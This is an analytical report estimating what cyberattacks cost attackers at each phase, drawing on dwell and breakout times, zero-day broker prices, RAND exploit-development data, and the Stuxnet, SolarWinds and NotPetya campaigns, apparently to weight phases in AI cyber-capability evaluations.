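| 0 | The attacker gets in |
| 3.4 | The attacker first tries to reach Active Directory, the Microsoft service that manages a network's accounts and permissions |
| 78.8 | Data leaves the network |
| 80.7 | The defender detects the attack |

Each figure in this timeline summarises many cases, not all of which included data theft, so the timeline doesn't describe any single intrusion. It still shows that these times are a poor measure of how much work an attacker does. More than nine-tenths of the period falls between the attempt on Active Directory and the theft, and an attacker could have spent those 75 hours searching for valuable files, sleeping, or working on another victim.

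The attempt on Active Directory came after 11 hours in the previous year's report, and Sophos says that attackers had sped up by 70%, meaning that the time fell by 70%. The same change would be an increase in speed of more than 220% if calculated CrowdStrike's way.

### Elapsed time and hands-on effort

Effort inside a network, in human-days, is the total hours that everyone involved spends working on the intrusion, divided by eight. Dwell time does not measure how many people worked or for how many hours.

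In one invented intrusion, a spy stays in a network for 122 days and spends two hours a week collecting new documents, a total of about 35 hours, or 4.4 human-days. In another, the three members of a ransomware crew each work ten hours a day for three days, a total of 90 hours, or about 11 human-days. The crew does more than twice as much work as the spy, even though the spy's dwell time is about 40 times as long.

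In a case Sophos describes, an attacker sent phishing e-mails to a company's employees, then sent a second wave from an account captured in the first. A third wave followed nearly a week later. One of the attacker's earlier logins had stayed valid because the company was slow to reset passwords and end open sessions. The gap adds nearly a week to any measure of elapsed time, though keeping the login took the attacker no work.

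Attackers may also wait until the victim's business hours are over. Sophos found that 88% of ransomware deployments and 79% of data thefts happened outside those hours. This is weaker evidence of deliberate waiting than it seems, because nights and weekends make up about 70% of the week (118 of 168 hours, if business hours are 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. from Monday to Friday). The data theft figure is only a little above chance. An attacker in a distant time zone could also produce this pattern without waiting.

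Incident responders could measure an attacker's effort better than they do now. Surviving logs show when the intruder was active, so responders could publish the number of active hours alongside the dwell time. This number would leave out work the attacker did elsewhere, such as reading stolen documents, but it would distinguish a week of heavy activity in the network from a week with little or none.

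### Work before entry

Timing starts when the attacker gets in, so the largest omission is everything the attacker did before then, including the work of obtaining a password. In 42% of Sophos' cases, the attacker used stolen login details and investigators couldn't establish how they had been stolen. Someone may have stolen them long before the intrusion and sold them on.

One published measure, time to exploit, does start outside the victim's network. It is the time between the release of a patch for a vulnerability and an attack that uses the vulnerability. It shows when attackers struck relative to the patch, not how long they took to write the exploit, so it doesn't measure weaponization. Kutscher reports that the mean for 2025 was minus seven days, because attackers often exploited vulnerabilities before a patch existed. They may have started work months before they struck.

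Sophos' median for a similar measure is plus 322 days, from 52 cases where investigators could confirm the vulnerability. Sophos timed the attack on each victim, whereas Mandiant's mean presumably uses the first known attack on each vulnerability. An attacker who uses a year-old exploit hasn't spent a year on it, so Sophos' median doesn't measure how much work weaponization takes either.

### Why 29 minutes divided by 14 days is not a cost share

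CrowdStrike's breakout time of 29 minutes and Mandiant's dwell time of 14 days are not directly comparable. The first is a mean from criminal cases, and the second is a median from investigations that also include espionage. Twenty-nine minutes is 0.14% of 14 days (20,160 minutes), but that ratio is not a reliable reason to give the steps up to breakout almost no weight.

This last problem would remain even if both numbers came from the same intrusions. Here are three invented ones, with a mean breakout time of 29 minutes and a median dwell time of 14 days:

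| Intrusion | Breakout time | Dwell time | Breakout as a share of dwell time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 min | 2 days | 0.10% |
| B | 12 min | 14 days | 0.06% |
| C | 72 min | 200 days | 0.03% |

Dividing 29 minutes by 14 days again gives 0.14%, which is higher than the share in any of the three intrusions. This is because C's long breakout time raises the mean breakout time, but its 200-day dwell time doesn't affect the median dwell time.

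Calculating the share separately for each intrusion would fix that, but the result would still be a share of elapsed time. Suppose the attacker in B worked for all 12 minutes of the breakout and for four hours in total during the 14 days. Breakout would then be 5% of the work inside the network, though only 0.06% of the elapsed time. If the attacker had also spent ten human-days on preparation, breakout would be about 0.24% of all the work. Only this last figure is a cost share. Calculating it requires the attacker's working time inside the network and the time spent on preparation, and neither company publishes these.

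### Which claims about cost the times support

Short times are more informative about effort than long ones, because nobody can work for longer than the time that passes. If the average breakout takes 29 minutes, one person spends an average of at most 29 minutes on it, or about 6% of an eight-hour human-day. Even five people would spend less than two and a half hours combined. A long time doesn't show how much work was done, since an intruder may work hard for 122 days or hardly at all.

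This limit provides a check on the expert survey by Rodriguez and colleagues. The survey's averages convert to about four human-days for installation and nine for command and control, far more than anyone could fit into 29 minutes. The survey covered thirteen unusually damaging attacks, while CrowdStrike's average covers ordinary crime, so the two don't contradict each other. But if criminals put similar effort into these phases, they must do most of the work before entry, by building tools and setting up servers, or after the breakout. An AI test that covers only the minutes around the breakout would leave out that work.

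One company's times can also be compared over time, as long as the sample and definitions stay the same. CrowdStrike's averages are good evidence that criminals who move to a second machine now do so sooner, but much weaker evidence of why. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks both credit AI, while Sophos' incident responders saw only one verified use of generative AI by an attacker in the year's cases, a fake video. Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year in which AI directly caused breaches. Better scripts and earlier cooperation between criminal groups could also shorten the times.

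The gap between 122 days for espionage and minutes or hours for the fastest crime is a reason to weight the two separately, though it doesn't show which costs more.

Dwell time and breakout time don't provide weights for reconnaissance, weaponization or delivery. An evaluator who weighted phases by the time attackers spend inside networks would give these three zero weight, although they account for about 63% of the average cost in the expert survey.

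## What do exploit prices say about the cost of weaponization?

Weaponization is one of the few phases with public prices, because companies called exploit brokers publish what they will pay for zero-day exploits. Their top offers for phone exploits run to millions of dollars, while an exploit for an office firewall sells for about $100,000. These prices help estimate what an attacker might spend to buy an exploit. They don't reliably show how much work it takes to develop one, and most intrusions don't begin with an exploit.

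### What a listed price covers

A broker buys exploits from the researchers who develop them and resells them, usually to governments or to companies that make spyware. Nobody tells the software's maker about the flaw, because a patch would make the exploit far less valuable. The broker pays partly for this secrecy. According to CERT-EU's *Android exploits commanding higher price than ever before* (2019), a memo from the EU institutions' cybersecurity service, software makers such as Google paid up to $200,000 for reports of critical flaws. The broker Zerodium was offering up to $2.5 million for an Android exploit at the time.

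The highest offers apply only to the best exploits. Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, considers only fully working zero-day exploits and pays between $10,000 and $9 million for a full chain or an exclusive new capability, according to SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*. A full chain combines exploits for several flaws to take complete control of a device. The most expensive chains are "zero-click", meaning they work without any action by the phone's owner.

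A listed price is the most a broker offers for an exclusive, reliable exploit. It covers only part of weaponization in the broad sense, because the buyer still needs malware and has to fit the exploit into an operation.

### From $2 million to $20 million

Four brokers made these public offers for zero-click phone chains between 2019 and 2025:

| Year | Broker | iPhone | Android |
|---|---|---|---|
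| 2019 | Zerodium | $2 million | $2.5 million |
| 2023 | Operation Zero | $20 million | $20 million |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | $7 million | $5 million |
| 2025 | Advanced Security Solutions | $20 million | $20 million |

Each row is a different buyer, so the table doesn't show how much prices rose. Crowdfense's own offers are a better measure. They went from $3 million for either kind of phone in 2019 to $7 million for an iPhone and $5 million for Android in 2024. (Crowdfense's $9 million maximum is for chains that arrive by text message.)

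The two offers of $20 million deserve more suspicion. Operation Zero, a Russian broker whose customers are outside NATO, made one of them. SecurityWeek's *Russian Zero-Day Acquisition Firm Offers $20 Million for Android, iOS Exploits* reports that the broker raised its offer from $200,000 to $20 million. CPO Magazine instead describes $200,000 as the bottom of the new range and much closer to the usual price. Advanced Security Solutions made the other offer in the month it was founded, according to Red Hot Cyber's *$20 million in zero-day exploits from broker Advanced Security Solutions* (2025).

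Publishing an offer to buy exploits costs nothing. Krebs on Security's *Felons, Fraudsters Flog Offensive Cybersecurity Startup* (2026) describes a company that advertised million-dollar payouts and turned out to belong to two convicted felons.

Public offers can also be lower than what buyers actually pay. Operation Zero's chief executive told TechCrunch that Zerodium and Crowdfense were probably paying more than their public lists showed. He had an interest in making his own offer look normal, but his claim has some independent support. In *RAND Zero Days Thousands of Nights*, blkstone (2017) quotes a study by the American research organisation RAND in which a vulnerability research firm put its prices at three to five times those on Zerodium's list. A listed price is the most that one buyer publicly offers, and other buyers may pay more.

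### What sellers have received

Records of completed exploit sales are rare, and the best recent one comes from the case of Peter Williams, a manager at an American defence contractor. He stole at least eight exploit components from his employer and sold them to a Russian broker, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*. The broker was Operation Zero. Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* puts the value of the contracts at $4 million, or $500,000 per tool. But Williams seems to have received only about $1.3 million, or about $162,500 per tool. ClearanceJobs' *U.S. Defense Contractor Faces 87 Months in Prison for Selling Secrets* (2026) reports that a court ordered him to forfeit that amount.

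*Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a compilation made largely by AI agents, compares this average with Operation Zero's offer of $20 million and concludes that the offer was 124 times the real price. The comparison is invalid because Williams sold components, while the $20 million was for a complete chain of phone exploits. The sale does show that a contract's value can be three times what the seller ends up with.

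The same compilation lists purchases from the leaked e-mails of Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company. Hacking Team paid $95,000 for a Windows exploit that the seller had priced at $150,000, and $80,500 for an Adobe Reader exploit listed at $100,000. It also paid about $40,000 each for non-exclusive exploits, which the developer could also sell to others. These figures need checking, because the compilation gets the date of Williams' sentence wrong. They do fit the general pattern that sellers often get less than the advertised price.

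### Why firewall exploits are cheaper

Attackers who want to get into a company's network often don't need to break into a phone. They can attack an edge device, such as a firewall or router, which sits between the network and the internet. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* surveyed public price lists in early 2026 and found that Crowdfense offered these amounts:

| Target | Highest offer |
|---|---|
| iPhone, zero-click chain | $5–7 million |
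| Android, zero-click chain | $5 million |
| Cisco, Fortinet, Citrix or SonicWall device | $100,000 |
| Juniper device | $75,000 |
| D-Link, TP-Link or Netgear router | $50,000 |

An iPhone chain therefore costs 50 to 70 times as much as an exploit for a Cisco device. Operation Zero's prices differed even more. The security journalist Paganini reports that it offered up to $200,000 for exploits for two brands of firewall, which is 1% of what it offered for phone exploits.

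TrendAI, a security company that runs its own programme for buying vulnerabilities, argues that edge exploits are underpriced for the access they give. It points to campaigns in which attackers used a single edge exploit on hundreds of victims. It also compares Crowdfense's offers for exploits with the prizes at TrendAI's own hacking contest, where researchers break into fully patched devices. Crowdfense pays about 20 to 40 times as much as the contest for phone exploits, but TrendAI estimates that it pays only two to five times as much for small-office router exploits.

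This second comparison is weaker than it looks. The router prizes ranged from $3,000 to $25,000, so an offer of $50,000 is 2 to 17 times as high. The contest also doesn't cover the Cisco and Fortinet firewalls that large organisations use. A useful exploit can also be cheap without being mispriced if enough people can supply it.

Low exploit prices are better evidence of how much work an exploit took than high ones. If researchers regularly sell firewall exploits for $100,000, then finding a flaw and developing the exploit can't usually cost them much more than that, including their failed attempts. At the $2,000 per human-day used earlier for the expert survey by Rodriguez and colleagues, $100,000 pays for 50 human-days. A price of $5 million would pay for 2,500 human-days, or ten years of one person's work, but the exploit may have taken much less work and be expensive because few others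 have one.

Supply can also change an exploit's price even when the work needed to develop it stays the same. In 2019, Zerodium offered less for an iPhone exploit chain than for an Android one, and its chief executive said this was because many iPhone exploits were available.

### How long it takes to develop an exploit

The best public data on the work involved come from the RAND study. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, analysed more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private research group that they call BUSBY. The data cover 2002 to 2016. For 159 of the exploits, they could calculate the time from the discovery of the flaw to a fully working exploit:

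| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Median | 22 days |
| Finished within a week | 31% |
| Finished within 31 days | 71% |
| Took more than 90 days | 10% |
| Shortest and longest | 1 day and 955 days |

The median exploit's 22 calendar days contain about 16 working days, so one person at $2,000 a day would cost at most about $31,000, and less if they also worked on other things. Ablon and Bogart point out that a long development time may include months when the developer set the exploit aside. They conclude that most of a zero-day's cost comes from its scarcity and its value to buyers rather than from labour.

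But the 22 days exclude the time spent finding the flaw, which the data do not record. People in the business told the researchers that finding a flaw generally takes longer than developing the exploit. If the search takes three months, or about 60 working days, the total is about 76 human-days, or $152,000. This is below the survey's average for weaponization, about 103 human-days and $206,700, which also covers malware. The two estimates are of the same order of magnitude, but the three months are an assumption.

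There are other reasons to think that 22 days is too low for a typical attacker. BUSBY's developers were specialists who could often reuse parts of earlier exploits. The completion times also leave out attempts that never produced a working exploit. The data are at least ten years old, and RAND has categories for Windows, Linux and Mac computers but no separate one for phones. Phone security has since improved so much that attackers usually need a chain of exploits where one might once have been enough.

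All the exploits came from one anonymous group, and no other team has published a comparable set. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* describes the group's members as active in both the market that serves governments and the one that serves software makers, and criminals may work quite differently.

### How long an exploit lasts

How long an exploit stays secret affects how many times an attacker can use it. For 127 exploits, Ablon and Bogart estimated that an average of 6.9 years passed between when the group BUSBY discovered the flaw and when someone else made it public (95% confidence interval: 5.4 to 8.8 years). A quarter of the exploits lasted 1.5 years or less, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. In a typical year, outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in BUSBY's stockpile.

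The average is an estimate from a statistical model, because many of the flaws were still secret when the data ended. Ablon and Bogart assumed that the risk of disclosure was the same every year, which fitted their data reasonably well. Exploits that BUSBY had bought lasted just 1.4 years on average, but there were very few of them. If the difference is real, an attacker who buys exploits has less time to use them than one who develops them.

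Other evidence is scarce. When RAND later modelled the cost of cyber weapons for the US Marine Corps, its researchers had trouble finding enough good sources on how long zero-day exploits last.

### Spreading the price over many targets

An exploit that costs $5 million doesn't add $5 million to every attack that uses it. Let P be the price of the exploit, n the number of targets, and c the other costs of attacking each target. The exploit's average cost share is then:

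Share = (P / n) / (P / n + c)

Suppose that the other costs are $100,000 per target. If the attacker uses a $5 million exploit once, it makes up 98% of the attack's cost. If they use it on fifty targets, its cost per target is $100,000 and its share falls to 50%. The table repeats the calculation for a firewall exploit that costs $100,000:

| Targets | Phone exploit, cost per target | Phone exploit, share | Firewall exploit, cost per target | Firewall exploit, share |
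|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5,000,000 | 98% | $100,000 | 50% |
| 10 | $500,000 | 83% | $10,000 | 9% |
| 50 | $100,000 | 50% | $2,000 | 2% |
| 500 | $10,000 | 9% | $200 | 0.2% |

With these numbers, the phone exploit stays above the 10% threshold for a bottleneck until the attacker has more than 450 targets. The firewall exploit drops below it at the tenth target. If TrendAI is right that attackers have used one edge exploit on hundreds of victims, buying the exploit was probably a very small part of the cost of each attack.

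Every use can also expose the exploit. If each attack has a 2% chance of doing so, an attacker can expect about fifty uses. If the chance is 10%, they can expect only ten, and the phone exploit's share goes back up to 83%. Careful attackers may therefore save an expensive exploit for a few important targets. Some operations need several exploits for a single target, as Stuxnet did with its four zero-days, which raises the cost per target further.

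Spyware companies spread the cost of exploits over all their customers. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* includes a 2016 price list, obtained by the press, for the Israeli company NSO. A customer paid $500,000 for installation and $650,000 for the first ten phones, or $115,000 per phone including installation. A hundred more phones cost $800,000, or $8,000 each. A government could attack a phone for far less than the price of a zero-click chain.

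As a phase weight, the cost share doesn't show how much money an attacker needs up front. An attacker with fifty targets must find $5 million for the exploit before the first attack, even though the exploit is only half the average cost. Anyone who can't raise that money is excluded, however cheap each attack would have been afterwards. The $5 million is therefore the relevant figure for who can start a campaign, while the 50% share is useful for calculating how much cheaper the campaign becomes when exploit prices fall. Halving the exploit's price would cut the campaign's total cost by a quarter.

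### How many intrusions begin with an exploit

Many attackers never face this cost. Kutscher reports that exploits were the most common way in among the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, but accounted for only 32%. Voice phishing, in which the attacker persuades someone over the phone to give them access, accounted for 11%. Another 10% began with an earlier compromise, often by a different group, and 6% with phishing e-mails.

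About two-thirds of the intrusions therefore started without an exploit, as far as the investigators could tell. The true figure may be somewhat lower, since the earlier compromises could have begun with an exploit. An attacker may also use one later to gain more control inside the network.

It is harder to say how many of the 32% involved a zero-day. Mandiant's mean time to exploit (minus seven days, counted from the patch) presumably counts each vulnerability once, however many victims it has, so a negative mean need not imply that most of these intrusions used zero-days. A spy might use a zero-day on three organisations before the patch, and criminals might use the same flaw on three hundred afterwards. The flaw's time to exploit would still be negative, although about 99% of its victims were attacked after it became public.

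TrendAI reports that a group it calls UNC5221 began attacking a flaw in a widely used remote-access product in mid-March 2025, about a month after the maker had released a patch. The attackers still needed an exploit, but it didn't have to be secret, and they could use the patch to locate the flaw.

So at most about 32% of intrusions began with a zero-day, and the share that began with a purchased one must be lower, since some attackers find their own. Weights for ordinary intrusions shouldn't include the price of a zero-day in every attack, though weights for espionage against well-defended targets might have to.

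### Whether AI has changed the price

AI models have become much better at finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. The security company Forescout reports that 55% of the models it tested a year earlier failed at basic vulnerability research and 93% failed to develop an exploit. In its 2026 tests, all the models completed the research tasks and half produced working exploits on their own. The best performers were Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, which newer versions have since replaced. Forescout's researchers also used AI to find four previously unknown flaws in the program OpenNDS, including one they had missed in a manual review.

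Cost figures are less reliable. Live in the Future's *Zero-Day Exploits Used to Cost $2.5 Million* claims that AI finds zero-days for $50, so the cost of discovery has fallen by 99.998%. The percentage comes from comparing the cost of finding one flaw with the $2.5 million Zerodium offered for a complete, reliable and exclusive phone exploit chain. *What Is a Bug Worth?* warns against this mistake, since a flaw, a partial exploit, a full chain and access to a network all have different prices.

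The $50 figure isn't a sound basis for a phase weight. If it covers only the successful run, it understates even the cost of finding a flaw. For example, if one $50 run in a hundred finds a real flaw, each find costs $5,000 before anyone checks the results or develops an exploit. A useful estimate would include the failed runs and the experts' time, and would specify which software it applies to.

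Public offers haven't fallen. Crowdfense's list still showed the 2024 prices when TrendAI looked at it in April 2026, and ForkLog found the same top offers for phones that year. In late 2025, Apple doubled its top reward for reporting a comparable exploit chain to $2 million, according to Schneier on Security's *Apple's Bug Bounty Program*. But brokers can leave a list unchanged while paying different amounts in private, so public offers are only weak evidence that actual prices have held steady.

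It is also unclear whether AI should raise or lower exploit prices. Cheaper discovery increases the supply of exploits, which should lower prices. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* argues that better tools also make the remaining flaws harder to find, which is why broker prices have kept rising. AISLE sells security tools and has an interest in this argument, and Crowdfense's unchanged price list doesn't show such a rise over the past two years.

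A commentary in IT Brief New Zealand suggests that AI may also help other people find the same flaw sooner. RAND's figure of 5.7% a year predates such tools. If the flaw behind the $5 million phone exploit became public after ten targets instead of fifty, the exploit's cost per target would rise from $100,000 to $500,000. The exploit's price would have to fall to $1 million to keep the cost per target at $100,000.

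## What did Stuxnet, SolarWinds and NotPetya cost, phase by phase?

An exploit is only one purchase within one phase, so analysts have to reconstruct complete campaigns to see how an attack's cost divides among the phases. Three campaigns are especially well studied. Stuxnet sabotaged an Iranian nuclear plant, SolarWinds spied on American agencies and companies, and NotPetya wrecked computers in Ukraine and many other countries. Investigators have documented much of what the attackers did and when, but nobody has published the attackers' budgets or timesheets, so every cost to them is either an estimate or unknown. The estimates put most of Stuxnet's cost in intelligence gathering, most of SolarWinds's in work inside the victims' networks, and most of NotPetya's in tools that somebody else had paid for.

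### Stuxnet: what the attackers did

Stuxnet damaged centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) reconstructs the campaign from the code and from what is known about the plant. The table adds the early version's stop date from *Vulnerabilities and Attacks Against Industrial Control Systems and Critical Infrastructures* (2021). It also adds the dates on which the attackers compiled the later versions, which come from the security company Symantec, as cited in *Offense-defense balance in cyberspace* (Malone, 2012), a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School.

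| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2003–2006 | Iran probably designs the pressure controls that the early version attacked |
| 2007 | Someone uploads the early version to a malware-scanning website, and no antivirus company recognises it |
| June 2009 | The attackers compile the first of three later versions |
| 4 July 2009 | The early version stops working, as programmed |
| March and April 2010 | The attackers compile the other two later versions |
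| Mid-2010 | A Belarusian antivirus company discovers Stuxnet |
| August 2010 | Iran cuts Stuxnet off from the attackers' servers |

The attackers therefore worked on Stuxnet for more than two years. The work must have taken even longer, because the 2007 version already relied on detailed knowledge of the plant.

Someone had to install the early version of Stuxnet on a computer that engineers used at the plant, or pass on an infected file. Later versions spread by themselves within trusted networks. Langner infers that the attackers may have lost direct access to the people who serviced the equipment. If so, they replaced the delivery cost of reaching those people with the weaponization cost of exploits that let the malware spread.

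*Vulnerabilities and Attacks Against Industrial Control Systems and Critical Infrastructures* lists five of these exploits as zero-days, but Microsoft had patched one of the flaws in 2008, which leaves four. No record shows what the attackers paid for them. At about $152,000 each, the rough labour cost worked out earlier from RAND's data, the four would cost about $0.6 million.

Testing probably cost much more. Langner argues that the attackers had to test both versions on centrifuges filled with real uranium gas, because empty ones behave quite differently. He concludes that they must have had a working copy of a cascade, the group of 164 centrifuges that Iran ran together. Broad, Markoff and Sanger (2011) reported in *Israeli Test on Worm Called Crucial in Iran Nuclear Delay*, citing unnamed experts, that Israel had tested the worm at Dimona, its desert nuclear site. American and Israeli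 officials would not discuss it.

Once Stuxnet reached the controllers, it ran without anyone directing it. The last phase therefore took little labour at the time, because the attackers had done that work while writing and testing the malware.

### Stuxnet: from $4.7 million to $1 billion

Malone wanted to compare what attackers and defenders spend, and he built up the attackers' side from public prices and salaries:

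| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Ten people for four years, at $87,644 a year each | $3.51 million |
| Their computers and networks | $0.24 million |
| One centrifuge | $0.02 million |
| 25% extra for secrecy | $0.94 million |
| Total | $4.71 million |

The 25% comes from a memoir of Lockheed's secret aircraft projects. Malone allows 40 person-years for programming, far more than Symantec's earlier estimate of 2.5 to 5, which assumed a core team of five to ten people working for six months. But Symantec's figure left out management, quality control and the people who set up test systems. Malone mentions long reconnaissance and live tests, yet his model leaves out intelligence gathering and includes only one centrifuge. A full cascade at his own price of $20,000 per machine would cost $3.3 million, excluding piping and gas.

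The political scientist Rebecca Slayton reached a far higher total. *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (Slayton, 2017) weighs the costs and benefits of Stuxnet for both sides. In *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017), she puts the attackers' spending in the hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran's spending on defence in the tens of millions.

Slayton's estimate uses a broader definition of the attack. In *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), a summary for policymakers, she argues that skilled labour, including nuclear engineers as well as hackers, dominated the costs, and she identifies intelligence as the major expense. Much of what an attacker must know about a plant like Natanz isn't stored on any computer, because engineers pass it on in person. Finding it out takes spies on the ground, who are expensive and run serious risks. Slayton also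 counts false starts and dead ends as part of the cost of an intrusion. She calls her results order-of-magnitude estimates and says she did the analysis largely to show how uncertain such figures are.

Malone's figure for Iran's defence, $34 million, agrees with Slayton's. They disagree only about how much the attackers spent, so Malone finds that the defender spent seven times as much as the attacker, while Slayton finds that the attacker spent more.

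The low salaries in Malone's estimate explain only a little of the gap between his total and Slayton's. If his ten people earned $500,000 a year, as in Google DeepMind's expert survey, his total would rise to about $25 million. Including a full cascade instead of one centrifuge would then raise it to about $29 million. Slayton's "hundreds of millions" means at least $200 million, so at least $171 million, or 85% of her total, has to come from work Malone doesn't price. If Slayton is right about intelligence, most of that belongs to reconnaissance.

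Other estimates fit the same pattern:

| Source | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Malone | $4.7 million | A development team, its equipment and one centrifuge |
| Langner, in 2011 | About $10 million | Developing Stuxnet |
| Raiu | $20 million | Creating the malware |
| Slayton | Hundreds of millions | The whole operation, including intelligence |
| Raiu | $1 billion | The whole operation |

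Langner's figure comes from Federal News Network's *Stuxnet holds appeal as alternative weapon of war* (2011). The two figures from Costin Raiu, who used to run research at the security company Kaspersky, are third-hand, because a reader quoted them from a news article in a comment on Cluley's *Stuxnet*. Cluley's article is about a Dutch news report that Stuxnet had cost over a billion dollars to develop. Cluley finds this hard to take seriously without an explanation of how anyone calculated it. Raiu's split offers one, since a billion dollars is easier to believe for the operation than for the software.

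By Raiu's figures, creating the malware was 2% of the cost. For the same attack, an evaluator who used Malone's model would give nearly all the weight to weaponization, while one who followed Slayton would give most of it to reconnaissance. Slayton's account is the better guide to what the campaign required, because the attackers could not have built the weapon without knowing the plant, but her total is too rough to turn into percentages.

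The political scientist Brandon Valeriano objects in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace* (2017) that Stuxnet is probably an outlier and that there is no good social-science reason to choose it as a case. Slayton replies that some cases deserve study because they are influential, even if they aren't typical. That is a fair defence of her article, which argues against the belief that attacking is always cheap, but it doesn't justify basing phase weights on Stuxnet, because the weights ought to describe more than one attack.

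### SolarWinds: one break-in, about a hundred victims

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program for managing computer networks. Attackers whom the US government identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a backdoor in its updates. The company published most of this timeline in January 2021:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 September 2019 | The attackers have access to SolarWinds' network |
| 12 September to 4 November 2019 | They insert test code into Orion |
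| 20 February 2020 | They compile and deploy the real backdoor |
| 26 March 2020 | Customers can download an update that contains it |
| 4 June 2020 | The attackers remove their code from SolarWinds' systems |
| 12 December 2020 | SolarWinds learns of the backdoor |

SolarWinds' chief executive later said that the attackers might have been looking around as early as January 2019. Even on the shorter timeline, they spent more than five months preparing before they deployed the backdoor. Three and a half of those months fell between the end of the test and the deployment, and nobody outside the group knows how much of that time they worked.

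After a customer installed the update, the backdoor stayed inactive for up to two weeks, according to FireEye, the security company that discovered the campaign. This delay made the backdoor harder to notice, and it cost the attackers almost nothing per victim because it was automatic.

The attackers then chose whom to spy on. SolarWinds told investors that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed the update. In February 2021 the White House counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies that the attackers had then compromised, or about 0.6% of 18,000. Microsoft estimated that the attackers took about a month to select victims and prepare separate tools and servers for each. After that, they had to work inside each network by hand.

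This helps to explain the odd result in the expert survey, in which the last phase took about $6.6 million and everything before it about $0.2 million. The attackers broke into SolarWinds once, but they had to repeat the work inside the victims' networks. Dividing $6.6 million by 109 victims gives about $61,000 each, or 30 human-days at the survey's salary. If every victim took that much work, the share of the last phase would depend on how many there were:

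| Victims | Everything before the last phase | Last phase | Share of the last phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.2 million | $0.06 million | 23% |
| 10 | $0.2 million | $0.61 million | 75% |
| 109 | $0.2 million | $6.6 million | 97% |

The survey's experts may not have reasoned this way, and some victims surely took far more work than others. But the table suggests that SolarWinds is an outlier partly because the survey counts about a hundred intrusions as one attack. The same operation against a single agency would look much more like the other twelve cases. To account for this, an evaluator could list the cost of the shared preparation separately from the cost per victim.

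The survey's total for SolarWinds, about $6.8 million, is also in doubt. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, said in February 2021 that certainly more than 1,000 engineers had worked on the attack. The survey's total pays for 3,400 human-days, or less than four days per engineer. Smith didn't explain how Microsoft had arrived at its number. He may have overestimated the size of the team, or the experts may have underestimated the work, and no public evidence settles the question.

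### NotPetya: exploits that cost the attackers nothing

NotPetya also came through a software update. The program was M.E.Doc, which many Ukrainian companies used for their accounts and tax returns. In 2020 the US Justice Department charged six officers of Russian military intelligence over this and other attacks. The dates of the updates are from ESET, a Slovak security company that analysed them:

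| Date in 2017 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft patches flaws in Windows |
| 14 April | A group called the Shadow Brokers publishes exploits for them, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed |
| 14 April | M.E.Doc sends out the first of three updates with a backdoor |
| 15 May and 22 June | M.E.Doc sends out the other two |
| 27 June | The attackers release NotPetya through M.E.Doc |

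The attackers were therefore inside M.E.Doc before the exploits became public, and at least 74 days before NotPetya. ESET thought it very unlikely that they could have written the backdoor without the program's source code. The time they took to get in and study the code is unknown, and so is the cost.

The leaked exploits helped NotPetya spread from one computer to the next. Three former NSA operators told the New York Times in 2019 that analysts had spent almost a year finding the flaw behind the best-known one, EternalBlue, and writing the code. One person working full-time for a year would cost $500,000 at the survey's salary, and the operators spoke of analysts in the plural. The NSA paid this cost, and the attackers got the result for nothing. (If Russian intelligence was behind the leak, as some suspect, it did pay something for the theft. Nobody has shown that publicly.)

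Weaponization still took work, because the attackers had to fit the exploits into their own malware, write the destructive part and test the whole thing. They also added ways to spread with stolen passwords, since many organisations had by then installed Microsoft's patch.

The last phase needed hardly any labour because NotPetya destroyed data automatically, so further victims did not add to the attackers' costs. This is the main difference from SolarWinds, where the attackers also reached thousands of organisations through one supplier. Spies have to read and select material, so each further victim adds work.

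### Damage to the victims

None of these costs can be inferred from the damage. The White House estimated that NotPetya caused $10 billion of damage worldwide, and in its indictment the Justice Department put the losses of three victims at nearly $1 billion. The expert survey's estimate for replicating the twelve attacks other than SolarWinds, including NotPetya, was only about $4 million in total.

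Stuxnet may have cost the attackers more than it cost Iran. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, report that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, possibly because of the worm. At Malone's price, they were worth $20 million, far less than Slayton thinks the attackers spent. Lost time mattered more to both sides, but experts also disagree about how much time Iran lost. Langner estimates two years, and Slayton less than three months.

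The attackers may have thought even a short delay was worth the money. Slayton estimates that both sides valued Iran's nuclear programme at around $10 billion a year, so she doubts either worried much about the cost of the operation.

### The three campaigns compared

In the comparison below, breaking into the software supplier counts as delivery, because that is how the malware reached its targets. The kill chain doesn't fit well here, because each of these break-ins was a complete intrusion with its own phases.

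| Phase | Stuxnet | SolarWinds | NotPetya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Learning how the plant worked. Estimated to be the largest cost | Studying how SolarWinds builds Orion. Unknown, but small in the survey | Studying M.E.Doc. Unknown |
| Weaponization | Two kinds of sabotage, four zero-days, a test site. Estimated at $5–20 million | Test code, then a backdoor. Unknown, but small in the survey | Leaked exploits at no cost. The rest is unknown |
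| Delivery | People with access to the plant. Unknown | Break-in at SolarWinds. Unknown, but small in the survey | Break-in at M.E.Doc. Unknown |
| Exploitation and installation | Mostly automatic. Unknown | Mostly automatic. Unknown, but small in the survey | Mostly automatic. Unknown |
| Command and control | Servers to monitor the spread. Unknown | Separate servers for chosen victims. Unknown, but small in the survey | M.E.Doc's own update server. Unknown, probably low |
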